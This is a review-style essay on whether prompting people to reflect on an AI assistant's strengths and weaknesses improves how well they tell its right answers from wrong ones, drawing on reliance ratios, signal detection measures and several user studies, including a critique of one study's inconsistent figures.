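# Effects of reflecting on AI strengths and weaknesses on trust and reliance

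## What reflection, trust and reliance mean, and how they are measured

AI assistants are sometimes wrong, so the people using them have to decide whether to accept each answer. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction have found that people accept some wrong advice and reject some correct advice. One proposed remedy is reflection, which means getting people to stop and think about what an AI does well and what it does badly. Some expect reflection to improve people's judgement. Others expect it mostly to make people wary of everything an AI produces, including good answers, and still others argue that thinking cannot replace facts about where the AI goes wrong.

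A tenant who wants to move out asks a chatbot to summarise her ten-page lease. The summary is clear and well organised, but it gives the notice period as one month when the lease requires two. If she relies on the summary when she writes to her landlord, she may owe an extra month's rent. If she ignores the whole summary because she has heard that chatbots make things up, she loses everything in it that was right. Professionals also rely on chatbot output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations to cases that a language model had made up.

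### Three kinds of reflection

The tenant could reflect in at least three ways, and an experiment on one of them is not automatically evidence about the others.

The tenant could think about chatbots in general before she starts and conclude, say, that they are good at plain wording and poor at exact figures. Teachers who bring AI into the classroom often ask for this sort of thinking. In *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026), students wrote open-ended responses about working with AI, and one remark was "AI has more information, people have experience". Such a remark may be true, but it isn't about any particular answer, so it helps with the lease only if the tenant remembers it when she reaches the notice period and sees that it applies there.

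The tenant could also practise with a critique exercise, in which people examine sample AI outputs for what is right and wrong before the main task. She might compare three AI summaries with the original leases and mark the mistakes. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) presents an exercise of this type, with feedback after each sample.

Or she could be stopped just before she copies "one month" into her letter and asked which clause supports it. This is a reflection prompt about the answer at hand. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) tested one on students who were deciding which AI writing suggestions to adopt. Some of the suggestions contained deliberate flaws, such as an invalid inference from analytic results. One group of 64 students had to write a brief justification each time they accepted or rejected one of the eight suggestions, while a group of 65 only had to choose. Both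 groups decided on each suggestion separately, so the comparison isolates the effect of writing a justification. Commercial writing tools with an "accept all" button do not require separate decisions. Researchers use the term cognitive forcing when an interface makes people think about the task before they can accept the AI's output.

Checking an AI's answers is different from reflecting on the AI itself, and a person can do either without the other. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) examined how 36 students conversed with a generative AI. Only 7 habitually checked responses against lecture notes and textbooks. When students did scrutinize, they focused on the outputs and showed little curiosity about the model that produced them. Conversely, a student could write a thoughtful page on the limits of AI and then paste in the next answer unread.

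All three activities differ from a plain statement of limitations, such as the line under a chat box warning that AI can make mistakes, because the tenant can read that line without thinking for herself. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), from Paderborn University, tested a stronger warning. Across four experiments, 131 people classified images with mock AI advice. Everyone learned beforehand that the AI performed well but made some errors. One group also read that errors can be obvious to humans, that intuition is a useful guide to the less obvious ones, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The extra warning did not improve their performance, and the Paderborn team drew a parallel with chatbot disclaimers. The experiments did not test what happens when people work out for themselves where the AI is weak.

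In a critique exercise with feedback, people reflect on the AI but also receive information about it. If they improve afterwards, the cause may be the reflection or the information.

### Trust and reliance

Trust here means a person's stated belief that an AI is competent and dependable. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. The Paderborn team asked participants five times during the task how much they trusted the advice and how much they distrusted it, with one question for each, on a scale from 1 to 7. They define trust a little differently, as a willingness to rely on AI in a situation of risk and uncertainty because one expects it to help with a goal. They also treat distrust as a separate dimension, not just the low end of trust. Someone who gladly uses an AI but still double-checks it may well be the ideal user, and a single trust scale can't represent that combination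 well.

Reliance is what a person does with an AI's advice, and researchers measure it by how often people adopt that advice. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people can rely on AI for reasons other than trust, such as saving time and reducing workload. For example, a tenant who doubts an AI's summary may still use it because she must send her letter tonight. People's own reports of how much they rely on an AI are only a rough guide to their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

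Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI advice, under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both. Ibrahim and colleagues also count delegating a task one should have kept as over-reliance. Most experiments leave that out because they need tasks with known correct answers. Researchers can check a diagnosis or whether a photograph is fake, but they have no comparable way to score a chatbot's advice about a career or a relationship.

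Detecting an error requires more than rejecting a wrong answer. If a chatbot's summary of a lease gives the wrong notice period, a tenant might discard it just because she dislikes chatbots. She has detected the error only if she notices that the lease requires two months' notice. The difference matters most for long outputs, which are often partly right. Students in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* frequently kept the structure of a response while rejecting its specifics, which a simple count of acceptances and rejections would not record.

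### Overall accuracy and single answers

Suppose the tenant believes that the chatbot gets eight in ten contract details right, and it does. Her belief is well calibrated because it matches the chatbot's actual accuracy, but she can't tell from it that the notice period is wrong. To catch that error, she needs discrimination, the ability to tell right AI answers from wrong ones.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models judging their own answers. A model can estimate its average error rate fairly well but be much worse at identifying which answers are wrong. One measure of the second ability is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On realistic factual questions, AUCs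 are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In one example, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also means losing more than half of the correct ones. A person who can only partly tell good answers from bad faces the same kind of trade-off.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measured both abilities in people by comparing their confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People did worse than the model on both calibration and discrimination. Both gaps narrowed when the type of explanation shown depended on the model's confidence, but the two abilities won't necessarily improve together in other cases.

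This matters particularly for general reflection, because it most directly affects beliefs about the AI as a whole. If the tenant believes the chatbot is wrong about a fifth of the time, she can use that to decide how much checking is worthwhile. To pick out the wrong answers, she needs a true belief about which visible features of an answer are associated with errors, such as dates or sums of money.

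### The two reliance ratios

To see whether advice changed anyone's mind, researchers commonly have people answer alone, show them the AI's advice, and let them answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 of them used such a sequence. It makes possible two ratios, which the review credits to Schemmer and colleagues (2023):

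- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the person was at first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the person was at first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. The debugging experiment by He and colleagues is one of the experiments that use them.

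The ratios leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. If the tenant already wrongly thought that the notice period was one month, and the chatbot confirmed it, an older scoring method would count her final answer as over-reliance, even though she would have made the same mistake alone. If they had agreed on the right answer, nobody could tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

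Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, computed equivalent rates from ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on topics including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and hotel reviews. People took the AI's advice in 34% of cases where it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases where it disagreed and was wrong. The typical failure in these data was therefore under-reliance, which doesn't fit well with the common picture of people believing whatever an AI tells them. But the rates cover only cases of disagreement, among people who had mostly formed a view of their own.

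The main limit of the ratios is that they require a first answer, and people often consult a chatbot because they don't have one. The tenant, for example, did not write her own summary before asking for one. Asking people to commit to an answer first may also change how they respond to the advice, and that step would then be part of the intervention being tested.

### Separating discrimination from caution

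Signal detection theory can split acceptance into two parts. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people watching for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and Berger and colleagues built on that work to analyse advice-taking.

The idea is that each AI answer gives the user some impression of how sound it is, and the user accepts answers that seem sound enough. Right answers tend to make a better impression than wrong ones, but the two overlap. Discrimination is how far apart the impressions of right and wrong answers are. Caution is how sound an answer must seem before the user accepts it. Greater caution leads the user to reject more wrong answers but also more right ones, and it doesn't make the user better at telling them apart.

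Let H be the share of right answers that a person accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the person accepts. The standard formulas, which also appear in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models act, are:

discrimination: d' = z(H) − z(F)

caution: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the average. Half the curve lies below the average, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the average, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of 0 means that the person accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A positive c means that the person leans towards rejecting answers, and a negative c means that they lean towards accepting them. The formulas assume that the impressions of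 right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true.

Berger and colleagues count only disagreements, so their H corresponds to relative AI reliance and their F to one minus relative self-reliance. Relative AI reliance averaged 34% overall and relative self-reliance 80%, which gives H = 0.34 and F = 0.20, or a d' of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6. People in those datasets were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad, and they tended to reject advice.

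The next example is invented and counts all answers. An AI gives a user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. A decision is sound if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. At first the user accepts 72 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. The other two rows of the table show the same user after two different changes.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Sound decisions (of 100) | d' | c |
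|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 72 | 12 | 80 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Only more cautious | 60 | 7 | 73 | 1.06 | −0.14 |
| Better at discriminating | 72 | 7 | 85 | 1.67 | −0.45 |

Over-reliance falls by exactly the same amount in both cases, from 12 accepted errors to 7. An experimenter who counted only accepted errors would report the same success twice. But the user who has merely become cautious also throws out 12 more right answers and ends up with fewer sound decisions than before. She would have done better to accept everything unread, which gives 80. The user who discriminates better gives up no right answers at all. (Her c rises as well, since she now accepts fewer answers in total, so a rise in c is no proof of harm.)

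Accepting fewer incorrect recommendations does not by itself show better judgement. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, randomly assigned reflection reduced students' acceptance of incorrect recommendations and brought their perception of their reliance closer to their behaviour. The first finding alone fits both the second and third rows of the table, and distinguishing them requires knowing how students' acceptance of correct recommendations changed. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance as a separate measure and only 8 reported under-reliance, although about ten used the paired ratios, which cover both.

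A combined score can also mislead in the other direction. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without explanations, both as a single combined recommendation and broken down into parts. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. They also made people follow the advice more, and this effect did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper therefore warns against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. When most of the advice is right, accepting more of it can raise the score without any improvement in judgement.

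Caution can still be worthwhile. If the AI in the example had been right only half the time, the same change in acceptance rates would have raised the number of sound decisions per hundred from 65 to 70. It also depends on the stakes. The cautious user gave up 12 right answers to avoid 5 errors, which is worthwhile if accepting an error does more than 2.4 times as much harm as needlessly rejecting a right answer. That is very probably true for the tenant, who has a month's rent at stake and could check the lease in ten minutes.

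d' is also unstable when the AI gives few wrong answers. If the cautious user had accepted 8 wrong answers instead of 7, her d' would have been 0.93 instead of 1.06, so small differences between individuals mean little. Studies also use d' to measure different abilities. In the Paderborn experiments, it measures how well people sorted the images themselves, for example real from fake, with the AI's help. In Berger and colleagues' work, it measures how well people told right advice from wrong. A person can improve on the first measure simply by following a good AI more often.

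## The case that reflection makes people judge AI answers more accurately

Supporters of reflection argue that people accept a chatbot's answer without checking it when nothing makes them suspicious, because the answer is complete, well worded and usually comes with reasons. The tenant had her lease and could have caught the wrong notice period by reading it, but nothing prompted her to look. On this view, people often already know enough to reject a bad answer, and a question like "what would make this wrong?" gets them to use what they know, without their having to learn anything new about the AI.

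If reflection improves judgement rather than just making people more cautious, acceptance of wrong answers should fall much further than acceptance of right ones, and d' should rise, because people who search for faults should find more of them in wrong answers. In *Critical Trust in Generative AI*, Mattison, Wilkins and Conrad hope for an attitude of "critical trust", which combines confidence in what the tool is useful for with scepticism about its limits. Critical trust is still a proposal, and a scale to measure it has yet to be developed.

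The premise that people accept AI answers by default has decent support, at least for people who are unsure. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), reliance on a language model was 83% from the first trial. In the paper's other experiments, the models changed people's minds 89% of the time when they started out unsure, but only 44% of the time when they started out confident. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, where people had mostly formed a view first, people rejected good advice more than they accepted bad advice. The argument therefore fits best when someone consults an AI before thinking much about the question, which is probably how most people use a chatbot.

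### Considering the opposite

The idea comes from psychology research that predates chatbots. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases in social judgement have the same cause, people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. If so, getting people to consider those possibilities should reduce the biases more than asking them to try harder to be fair.

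The two experiments by Lord and colleagues involved 150 people. One examined how people assess new evidence on a social issue, where they tend to find fault with whatever contradicts their views. The other examined how people test an impression of someone's personality, where they tend to look for confirmation. The researchers prompted participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. They told other participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the instruction to be fair did.

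Asking people to consider the opposite gives them a specific task. An instruction to be fair does not, because people who want to be fair usually believe they already are. That would also explain why the Paderborn team's written warning to stay cautious had so little effect.

However, these experiments differ in some ways from judging an AI's answer. Lord and colleagues studied people's own beliefs, whereas a chatbot's answer comes from outside. They measured how much prior beliefs influenced a judgement, and reducing that influence doesn't necessarily make the judgement more accurate. A factual answer also often has no single opposite. The opposite of "one month" could be two months, three months or no notice at all, so the tenant still has to find the clause.

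A bigger worry is that the technique may make people more cautious without making them better at telling good AI answers from bad ones. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review that looks to debiasing research for ways to reduce prejudice, describes two possible reasons why the technique works. People who think of an opposing possibility may simply split the difference between it and their first view. Or coming up with alternatives may make them feel less certain, so they move towards the middle of the scale. Either would correct a judgement that had been too extreme. But someone who splits the difference on every AI answer will doubt the good ones as much as the bad ones.

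Newer results are mixed. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, participants rated a supplier after seeing a high figure that tended to pull their ratings upwards. Those who considered the opposite put the likelihood of using the supplier again at 68%, against 74% for the others, while their rating of its service barely changed. Both differences are small, and the first is significant at the usual level only in a one-sided test. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) is closer to AI advice. An AI acting as devil's advocate consistently reduced over-reliance but also increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. The setup resembles Lord and colleagues' second method, since people were given the opposing view ready-made. One would expect this result if people settled somewhere between the two views. People who have to think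 of the objection themselves may do better, because they can notice when they fail to find a good one.

### Ren's experiment with three questions

In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Shaowei Ren tested questions of this sort with advice from a real chatbot. The experiment ran at Anhui University of Science and Technology in March and April 2026. Ren analysed data from 342 undergraduates in three groups of 114, after excluding 18 who had failed attention checks, skipped too many items or rushed.

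Each student did 24 short tasks with four options and one right answer. Some were logic or probability problems. In others, students chose the best conclusion from a small table or graph, or judged how credible a claim was. Everyone first answered alone and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One group then gave a final answer right away. The other two groups first consulted ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 without web access) and could ask it up to two follow-up questions.

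One of the ChatGPT groups also had to respond to three questions after the chat and before the final answer:

- What was my own reason for my answer, before I relied on the AI?
- Which part of the AI's explanation has evidence behind it, and isn't just fluent?
- What would make me reject the recommendation?

The third question comes close to asking people to consider the opposite. The questions prompt people to reflect on single answers, not on what ChatGPT is generally good or bad at. Ren's main results were as follows.

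| | Worked alone | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with the three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before and after (0–100) | 66.9 → 68.4 | 67.2 → 76.1 | 66.7 → 72.3 |
| Wrong advice accepted | – | 62.4% | 39.7% |
| Final answers correct | 65.8% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Seconds per task | – | 86.4 | 104.7 |

The three questions cut the odds of accepting a wrong recommendation by 60% (95% confidence interval 44% to 72%). ChatGPT's advice was right about two-thirds of the time in both ChatGPT groups, so better advice doesn't explain the drop. The questions also reduced how much confidence students gained from talking to ChatGPT. They added 18 seconds per task, or about seven minutes over the whole session. That is around six seconds per question, which is too short for deep reflection. Both groups were also told whether their final answers were correct. This feedback can't explain the difference alone,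 but the questions may have worked partly by getting students to use it.

The difference in final accuracy was smaller. Per 100 tasks, students with the questions accepted about eight fewer wrong recommendations than students without them (about 13 versus 21), but gave only 2.7 more right answers. A student who rejects a wrong option can still pick another wrong one, and some students may have turned down good advice. Given the spread of scores that Ren reports, a gap of 2.7 points between groups of this size gives a t of about 1.6, which could easily be chance.

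### Ren's figures do not fit together

Ren also reports that students' final answers matched ChatGPT's last recommendation in 59% of tasks without the questions and 47% with them. These rates are inconsistent with the accuracy figures.

The check relies only on each task having one right option. A student could therefore be right only by following correct advice from ChatGPT, or by rejecting wrong advice and then choosing the correct option. The table applies this to 100 tasks and generously assumes that everyone who rejected wrong advice then chose correctly.

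| Per 100 tasks | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with the three questions |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was wrong | 33.7 | 33.0 |
| Wrong advice followed (62.4% and 39.7% of these) | 21.0 | 13.1 |
| All advice followed, right or wrong | 59 | 47 |
| Right advice followed (the difference) | 38.0 | 33.9 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| Highest possible number of right answers | about 51 | about 54 |
| Right answers Ren reports | 72.4 | 75.1 |

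The reported accuracy is more than 20 points above the maximum in both groups. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, and neither can missing data, since fewer than 1% of the chats needed a ruling on what ChatGPT had finally recommended. Averaging over students who received different numbers of wrong answers would shift the results by far less than 20 points.

The agreement rates seem the most likely error. If they were correct, students using ChatGPT alone would have followed wrong advice more often (62%) than right advice (57%), and they would have done far worse than the group with no AI. But Ren describes both groups as following correct advice at similarly high rates. Ren also reports that students revised their answers towards ChatGPT's on 58.6% and 46.8% of trials, which round to the reported agreement rates of 59% and 47%. By the article's definitions, these quantities should differ,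 because agreement also includes every task where the student had the same answer as ChatGPT from the start. If students and ChatGPT were each right about two-thirds of the time, both must have been right on at least roughly a third of tasks.

Perhaps the same number was reported under two labels and is actually the share of disagreements in which the student switched. True agreement would then be between 70% and 80%, roughly the level needed to produce the accuracy figures. This is a guess, as the article gives no explanation. Ren offers to share the raw data, and a recount of the 5,472 ChatGPT-assisted answers would show whether the guess is right.

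If only the agreement rates are wrong, the main result still holds, because the comparison of 62.4% with 39.7% doesn't use them. But the error could be elsewhere. If the agreement and accuracy figures are correct, students accepted at most about 30% of wrong advice without the questions and at most about 7% with them, so the 62.4% and 39.7% figures are badly off. All of these figures come from one set of coded chats, so an error in one makes the others less reliable.

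The claim that reflection did not reduce acceptance of correct advice is weaker still. Ren shows this acceptance in a chart but gives no rates in the text. If we discard the agreement rates and keep everything else, students must have followed at least 90% of correct advice without the questions and at least 82% with them. Those limits allow anything from no drop to a drop of 18 percentage points. Ren also reports that reflection made students more aware of how much they relied on ChatGPT, but computed awareness from the doubtful agreement rates.

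It is also surprising that GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, got a third of short four-option problems wrong, and Ren does not say the tasks were chosen to make it fail. The study is some evidence that brief questions make people less likely to accept wrong answers, but it isn't enough on its own, and the size of its effect shouldn't be quoted without the caveat.

### Giving a reason for each decision

The writing experiment in *Think Before You Accept*, by Yan Tao, Jennifer Meyer and René Kizilcec, provides better evidence because it measured how often students accepted sound suggestions as well as flawed ones. Each student received eight suggestions for a data analysis proposal, four sound and four flawed. Students who only chose whether to accept each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones and 81% of the sound ones. Those who also had to write reasons for their choices accepted 41% of the flawed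 ones and 86% of the sound ones.

By the formulas in the previous section, d' rises from about 0.5 to about 1.3, and the share of sound decisions rises from 58% to just over 72%. The small increase for sound suggestions could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of a fall. Supporters of reflection predict this pattern, and general caution would not produce it.

Nobody told the students which suggestions were flawed or what kinds of flaws to expect, so the extra rejections had to come from what they already knew or could work out. Although everyone saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, 31% of the students who chose without writing reasons accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 16% of those who wrote reasons. Being asked for reasons may have made students suspect that something was wrong. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such a hint should have lowered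 acceptance of the sound suggestions too. They also can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending more time. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, those who wrote reasons took a median of about five minutes over the eight decisions, compared with two minutes for the others.

The students' written reasons are less encouraging than their decisions. One flawed suggestion offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Only 14 of the students who rejected it mentioned a factual error. Another 24 objected that the theory contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other objection. These 18 made the right decision without detecting the error, and a student who rejects evidence because it contradicts her argument will also reject good evidence. Students did much better with a suggestion that drew an illogical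 conclusion from possible results, and most of those who rejected it identified the flaw in its logic.

The contrast fits the theory behind reflection but also shows its limits. Anyone who thinks for a minute can see that a conclusion doesn't follow, but recognizing that a theory doesn't exist takes knowledge of the field or a search for the source, and a request for reasons provides neither. Tao and colleagues worry that such requests will mostly help students who are already well prepared, but they couldn't test this because they didn't measure prior knowledge.

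The study covered only one course, and half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a student would normally get from a current model. The researchers also did not check whether the revised proposals were any better. This is still the strongest single result in favour of the position, because students were randomly assigned to groups and the researchers counted how often they accepted both sound and flawed suggestions.

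### Students who critique AI-written text

Teachers have tried something closer to reflection on the AI as a whole, by having students mark its work. The evidence from these classes is too weak to justify the enthusiasm for them, because few have control groups and teachers mostly collect what students write about the experience.

*Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (Sadidi and Prestel, 2024) measured how trainee physics teachers in Germany rated the quality and helpfulness of ChatGPT's answers before and after a reflection exercise. The study took place in spring 2023 with 39 trainees, 15 of whom had never used ChatGPT. In the exercise, the trainees discussed an acoustics teaching plan that ChatGPT-3.5 had produced. For homework, they had it plan lessons on energy and power for 12- and 13-year-olds and judged the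 plans on clarity, correctness, appropriateness for the class, and precision.

The average quality rating fell from 3.16 to 2.66 out of 5, and the average helpfulness rating fell from 3.31 to 3.08. Sadidi and Prestel report that these changes were not statistically significant. The study had no control group, so there is no way to tell how much of the drop came from the critique. Trainees might have lowered their ratings after watching ChatGPT produce a poor lesson plan, even without a list of criteria.

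Individual ratings also moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. Three trainees lowered their rating of helpfulness by two points and three others raised it by two. Those who did not want to use ChatGPT again were mostly people who had never used it before. Some experienced users listed its faults but still rated it highly because they were impressed by its speed and examples. One trainee first rated the quality at 4, because of a paper written with ChatGPT's help, but ended at 2 with the comment "The more complex the question, the worse the answer." That belief is more useful than a general opinion of ChatGPT, high or low, because it helps the trainee decide which answers to check.

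The trainees' critiques in the acoustics discussion were uneven. All 39 noticed that ChatGPT had written learning goals with verbs such as "understand", which teachers can't measure directly. German teacher training stresses this point heavily. But 38 of the 39 missed that the tasks had no real-world context, although the assignment was to plan teaching around one and their introductory course had covered how. They had not yet received the four criteria. Most of those asked later found the criteria helpful, and one wrote that they wouldn't have known how to evaluate the answer without the criteria. So some of the benefit of a critique exercise may come from being told what to look for, which is more instruction than reflection.

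Studies of other classes only describe students' attitudes. Eight students in *Writing With Machines and Peers* (2025) wrote about their trust in the AI tools they had used on a writing course. Most called it partial or conditional, and at least one had come to trust AI more during the course. In *Prompting as a Critical Literacy Practice in Higher Education*, Samioti (2026) analysed reflections by 46 students in Greece whose tasks included asking ChatGPT to assess a hoax article about a chocolate diet. They liked its speed but stayed wary of its reliability. These accounts suggest that critique doesn't simply make people distrust AI. But students writing for a course on critical thinking know which attitude their teachers hope to see, and neither study tested whether they got better at spotting wrong answers.

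### No direct test

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no experiment that tested this directly by randomly assigning some people to list both the strengths and the weaknesses of an assistant's outputs, then measuring how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones. The closest study, by Tao and colleagues, asked for a reason for or against one suggestion at a time. *I'm Not as Good as AI* (2026) investigates metacognitive prompts for responsible AI use, but it examines learning anxiety and people's confidence in their own ability rather than how well they judge answers.

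Supporters could argue that people should also reflect on an AI's strengths, because naming what it does well protects them against rejecting everything, and a balanced list is more accurate than a list of faults. There is some reason to doubt that this would work so well, since people who have to find something good in an answer can generally do so even when the answer is wrong. When Tao and colleagues' students justified accepting a flawed suggestion, they usually gave it vague praise, such as that extra evidence is always nice. The trainee teachers most impressed by ChatGPT's strengths were the ones whose ratings did not fall because of its faults.

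## The case that attention to weaknesses makes people reject good answers too

Critics of reflection argue that thinking about an AI's mistakes makes people more cautious but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot summarizes a tenant's lease and gets only the notice period wrong. After spending ten minutes reading about other chatbot mistakes, she trusts the summary less, but nothing she has read points to the notice period, so she doubts the correct lines as much as the wrong one. In signal detection terms, her threshold for accepting an answer (c) rises, but her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') stays the same.

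The harm from rejecting the correct summary depends on what she does instead. If she reads the lease, she loses ten minutes but gets the right answer. If the lease is in a language she barely reads, she has to guess, and her guess is probably worse than the summary. Caution is therefore most harmful when the AI is more accurate than the person and the person can't easily check its answer.

Psychologists have long known that people drop an algorithm after seeing it make even minor mistakes and forgive a human adviser more readily, a pattern they call algorithm aversion. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested for a similar reaction to a tool that draws diagrams. The 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong, depending on the group. They then bid for the chance to use the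 tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

Bidding less after more errors is sensible. The average bid did not differ significantly between errors on simple diagrams and errors on complicated ones, which fits the critics' argument better. The number of errors seems to have mattered more than where they occurred. But participants bid before seeing any output, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught a bad diagram.

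### Practice on a fake-review detector

The debugging experiment by He and colleagues addresses the question more directly. Its results contradicted the researchers' expectation that practice in criticising an AI would help people rely on it more appropriately.

The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or came from people who had never stayed at the hotel. They had a list of tips, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives and genuine ones more detail about the layout of the room. For each review, they first answered alone. They then saw the AI's verdict, with highlights on the ten words that had influenced it most, and gave a final answer. Everyone did ten reviews, then a middle set of eight, then ten more. The AI was right on eight reviews in each batch of ten, but participants never learned that figure or which of those verdicts were right.

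For 177 participants, the middle set was a critique exercise. They read the AI's verdict, corrected any highlights they thought misleading and decided whether the verdict was right. After each review, they learned whether the AI had been right and which highlights they should have changed. The other 57 participants, the control group, did the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks, without feedback.

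He and colleagues picked the eight reviews to give a balanced view of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. The AI's verdict was right on four and wrong on four, and its highlights were helpful on two of each. One group saw the reviews in random order, another saw them ordered from the AI's best work to its worst, and a third saw them from worst to best.

| | All critique groups, before | After | Worst-first group, before | After |
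|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Final answers correct | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

After the exercise, participants who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct answer in 30% of cases instead of 38%. This accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. Scores on four scales of self-reported trust fell only slightly, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

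These figures don't quite match the critics' prediction. If people had only become harder to persuade, they should also have resisted wrong advice more often, and relative self-reliance should have risen, but it fell slightly. Applying the formulas for d' and c to the averages gives a small rise in caution, from about 0.33 to 0.40, and a fall in discrimination, from about zero to −0.25. A negative d' would mean that people followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, but there is too little data to conclude that. Each person saw only two wrong verdicts per batch, and relative self-reliance counts only those on which the person was right at first, roughly one per batch. It is safer to conclude that discrimination was close to zero beforehand and that the exercise did not improve it.

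It is also unclear whether the exercise caused the drop. The table compares the same people before and after the exercise, and they may have been tired by the second batch. Sessions took 51 minutes on average, although the researchers had planned for 30. A control group helps rule this out, but He and colleagues found no significant differences when they compared the changes across all four groups. With about 58 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect in either direction. The study is decent evidence that this exercise brought no large benefit, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

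The order of the examples had no reliable effect either. He and colleagues advise against opening with an AI's failures, because the worst-first group's relative AI reliance fell the furthest. But that group started higher than the others and finished at 0.29, almost the same as the 0.30 for the three critique groups together, so a chance difference at the start could explain the steeper fall. In the best-first group, 14 of 60 people got at least 80% of the second batch right without agreeing with the AI every time, compared with nine in each of the other critique groups. The control group had 11, so this is weak evidence that order matters.

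### Balanced examples and representative examples

One explanation for the drop in reliance is that the practice examples understated the AI's accuracy. They included equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, but the AI was right in 80% of cases in the main task. Anyone who took the examples as representative would have concluded that the AI was right only about half the time.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a task has two options, the AI is right with probability a, the person is right with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the AI is:

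a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

The published accuracy and reliance figures imply that participants would have judged about 58% of the reviews correctly without the AI. With p = 0.58, the formula gives these results.

| How often the AI is right overall | Chance that the AI is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the practice set | 42% |
| 60%, roughly what participants estimated beforehand | 52% |
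| 80%, as in the main task | 74% |

Participants should have switched to the AI's answer in nearly every disagreement, unless they had a specific reason not to. But before the exercise they thought the AI had been right on only about six of the ten reviews, which would mean that when they disagreed, they and the AI were about equally likely to be right. If the exercise lowered their estimate towards five in ten, it was reasonable for them to keep their own answers. On this account, they reasoned well from a misleading sample, and a more typical set of examples would have fixed the problem.

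But their estimates hardly changed. The average across the three critique groups went from 6.0 to 5.9 out of ten, and even in the worst-first group it fell only from 6.0 to 5.6. The question was about the ten reviews they had just done, so someone could have come to doubt the AI in general without lowering their estimate for those ten. However, if the practice set had taught people that the AI was right half the time, their estimates would probably have dropped more.

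The experiment with diagrams, in which people learned the exact error rate in the sample, suggests the same thing. A bidder who cared only about expected winnings and assumed the tool's error rate would stay the same should have been willing to pay up to 45 cents after seeing one error in ten and 25 cents after seeing five. The actual gap between bids was 6 cents, not 20. Some of the shortfall may come from people doubting their own ability to write a good prompt, but a sample full of errors does seem to lower bids less than expected winnings would justify.

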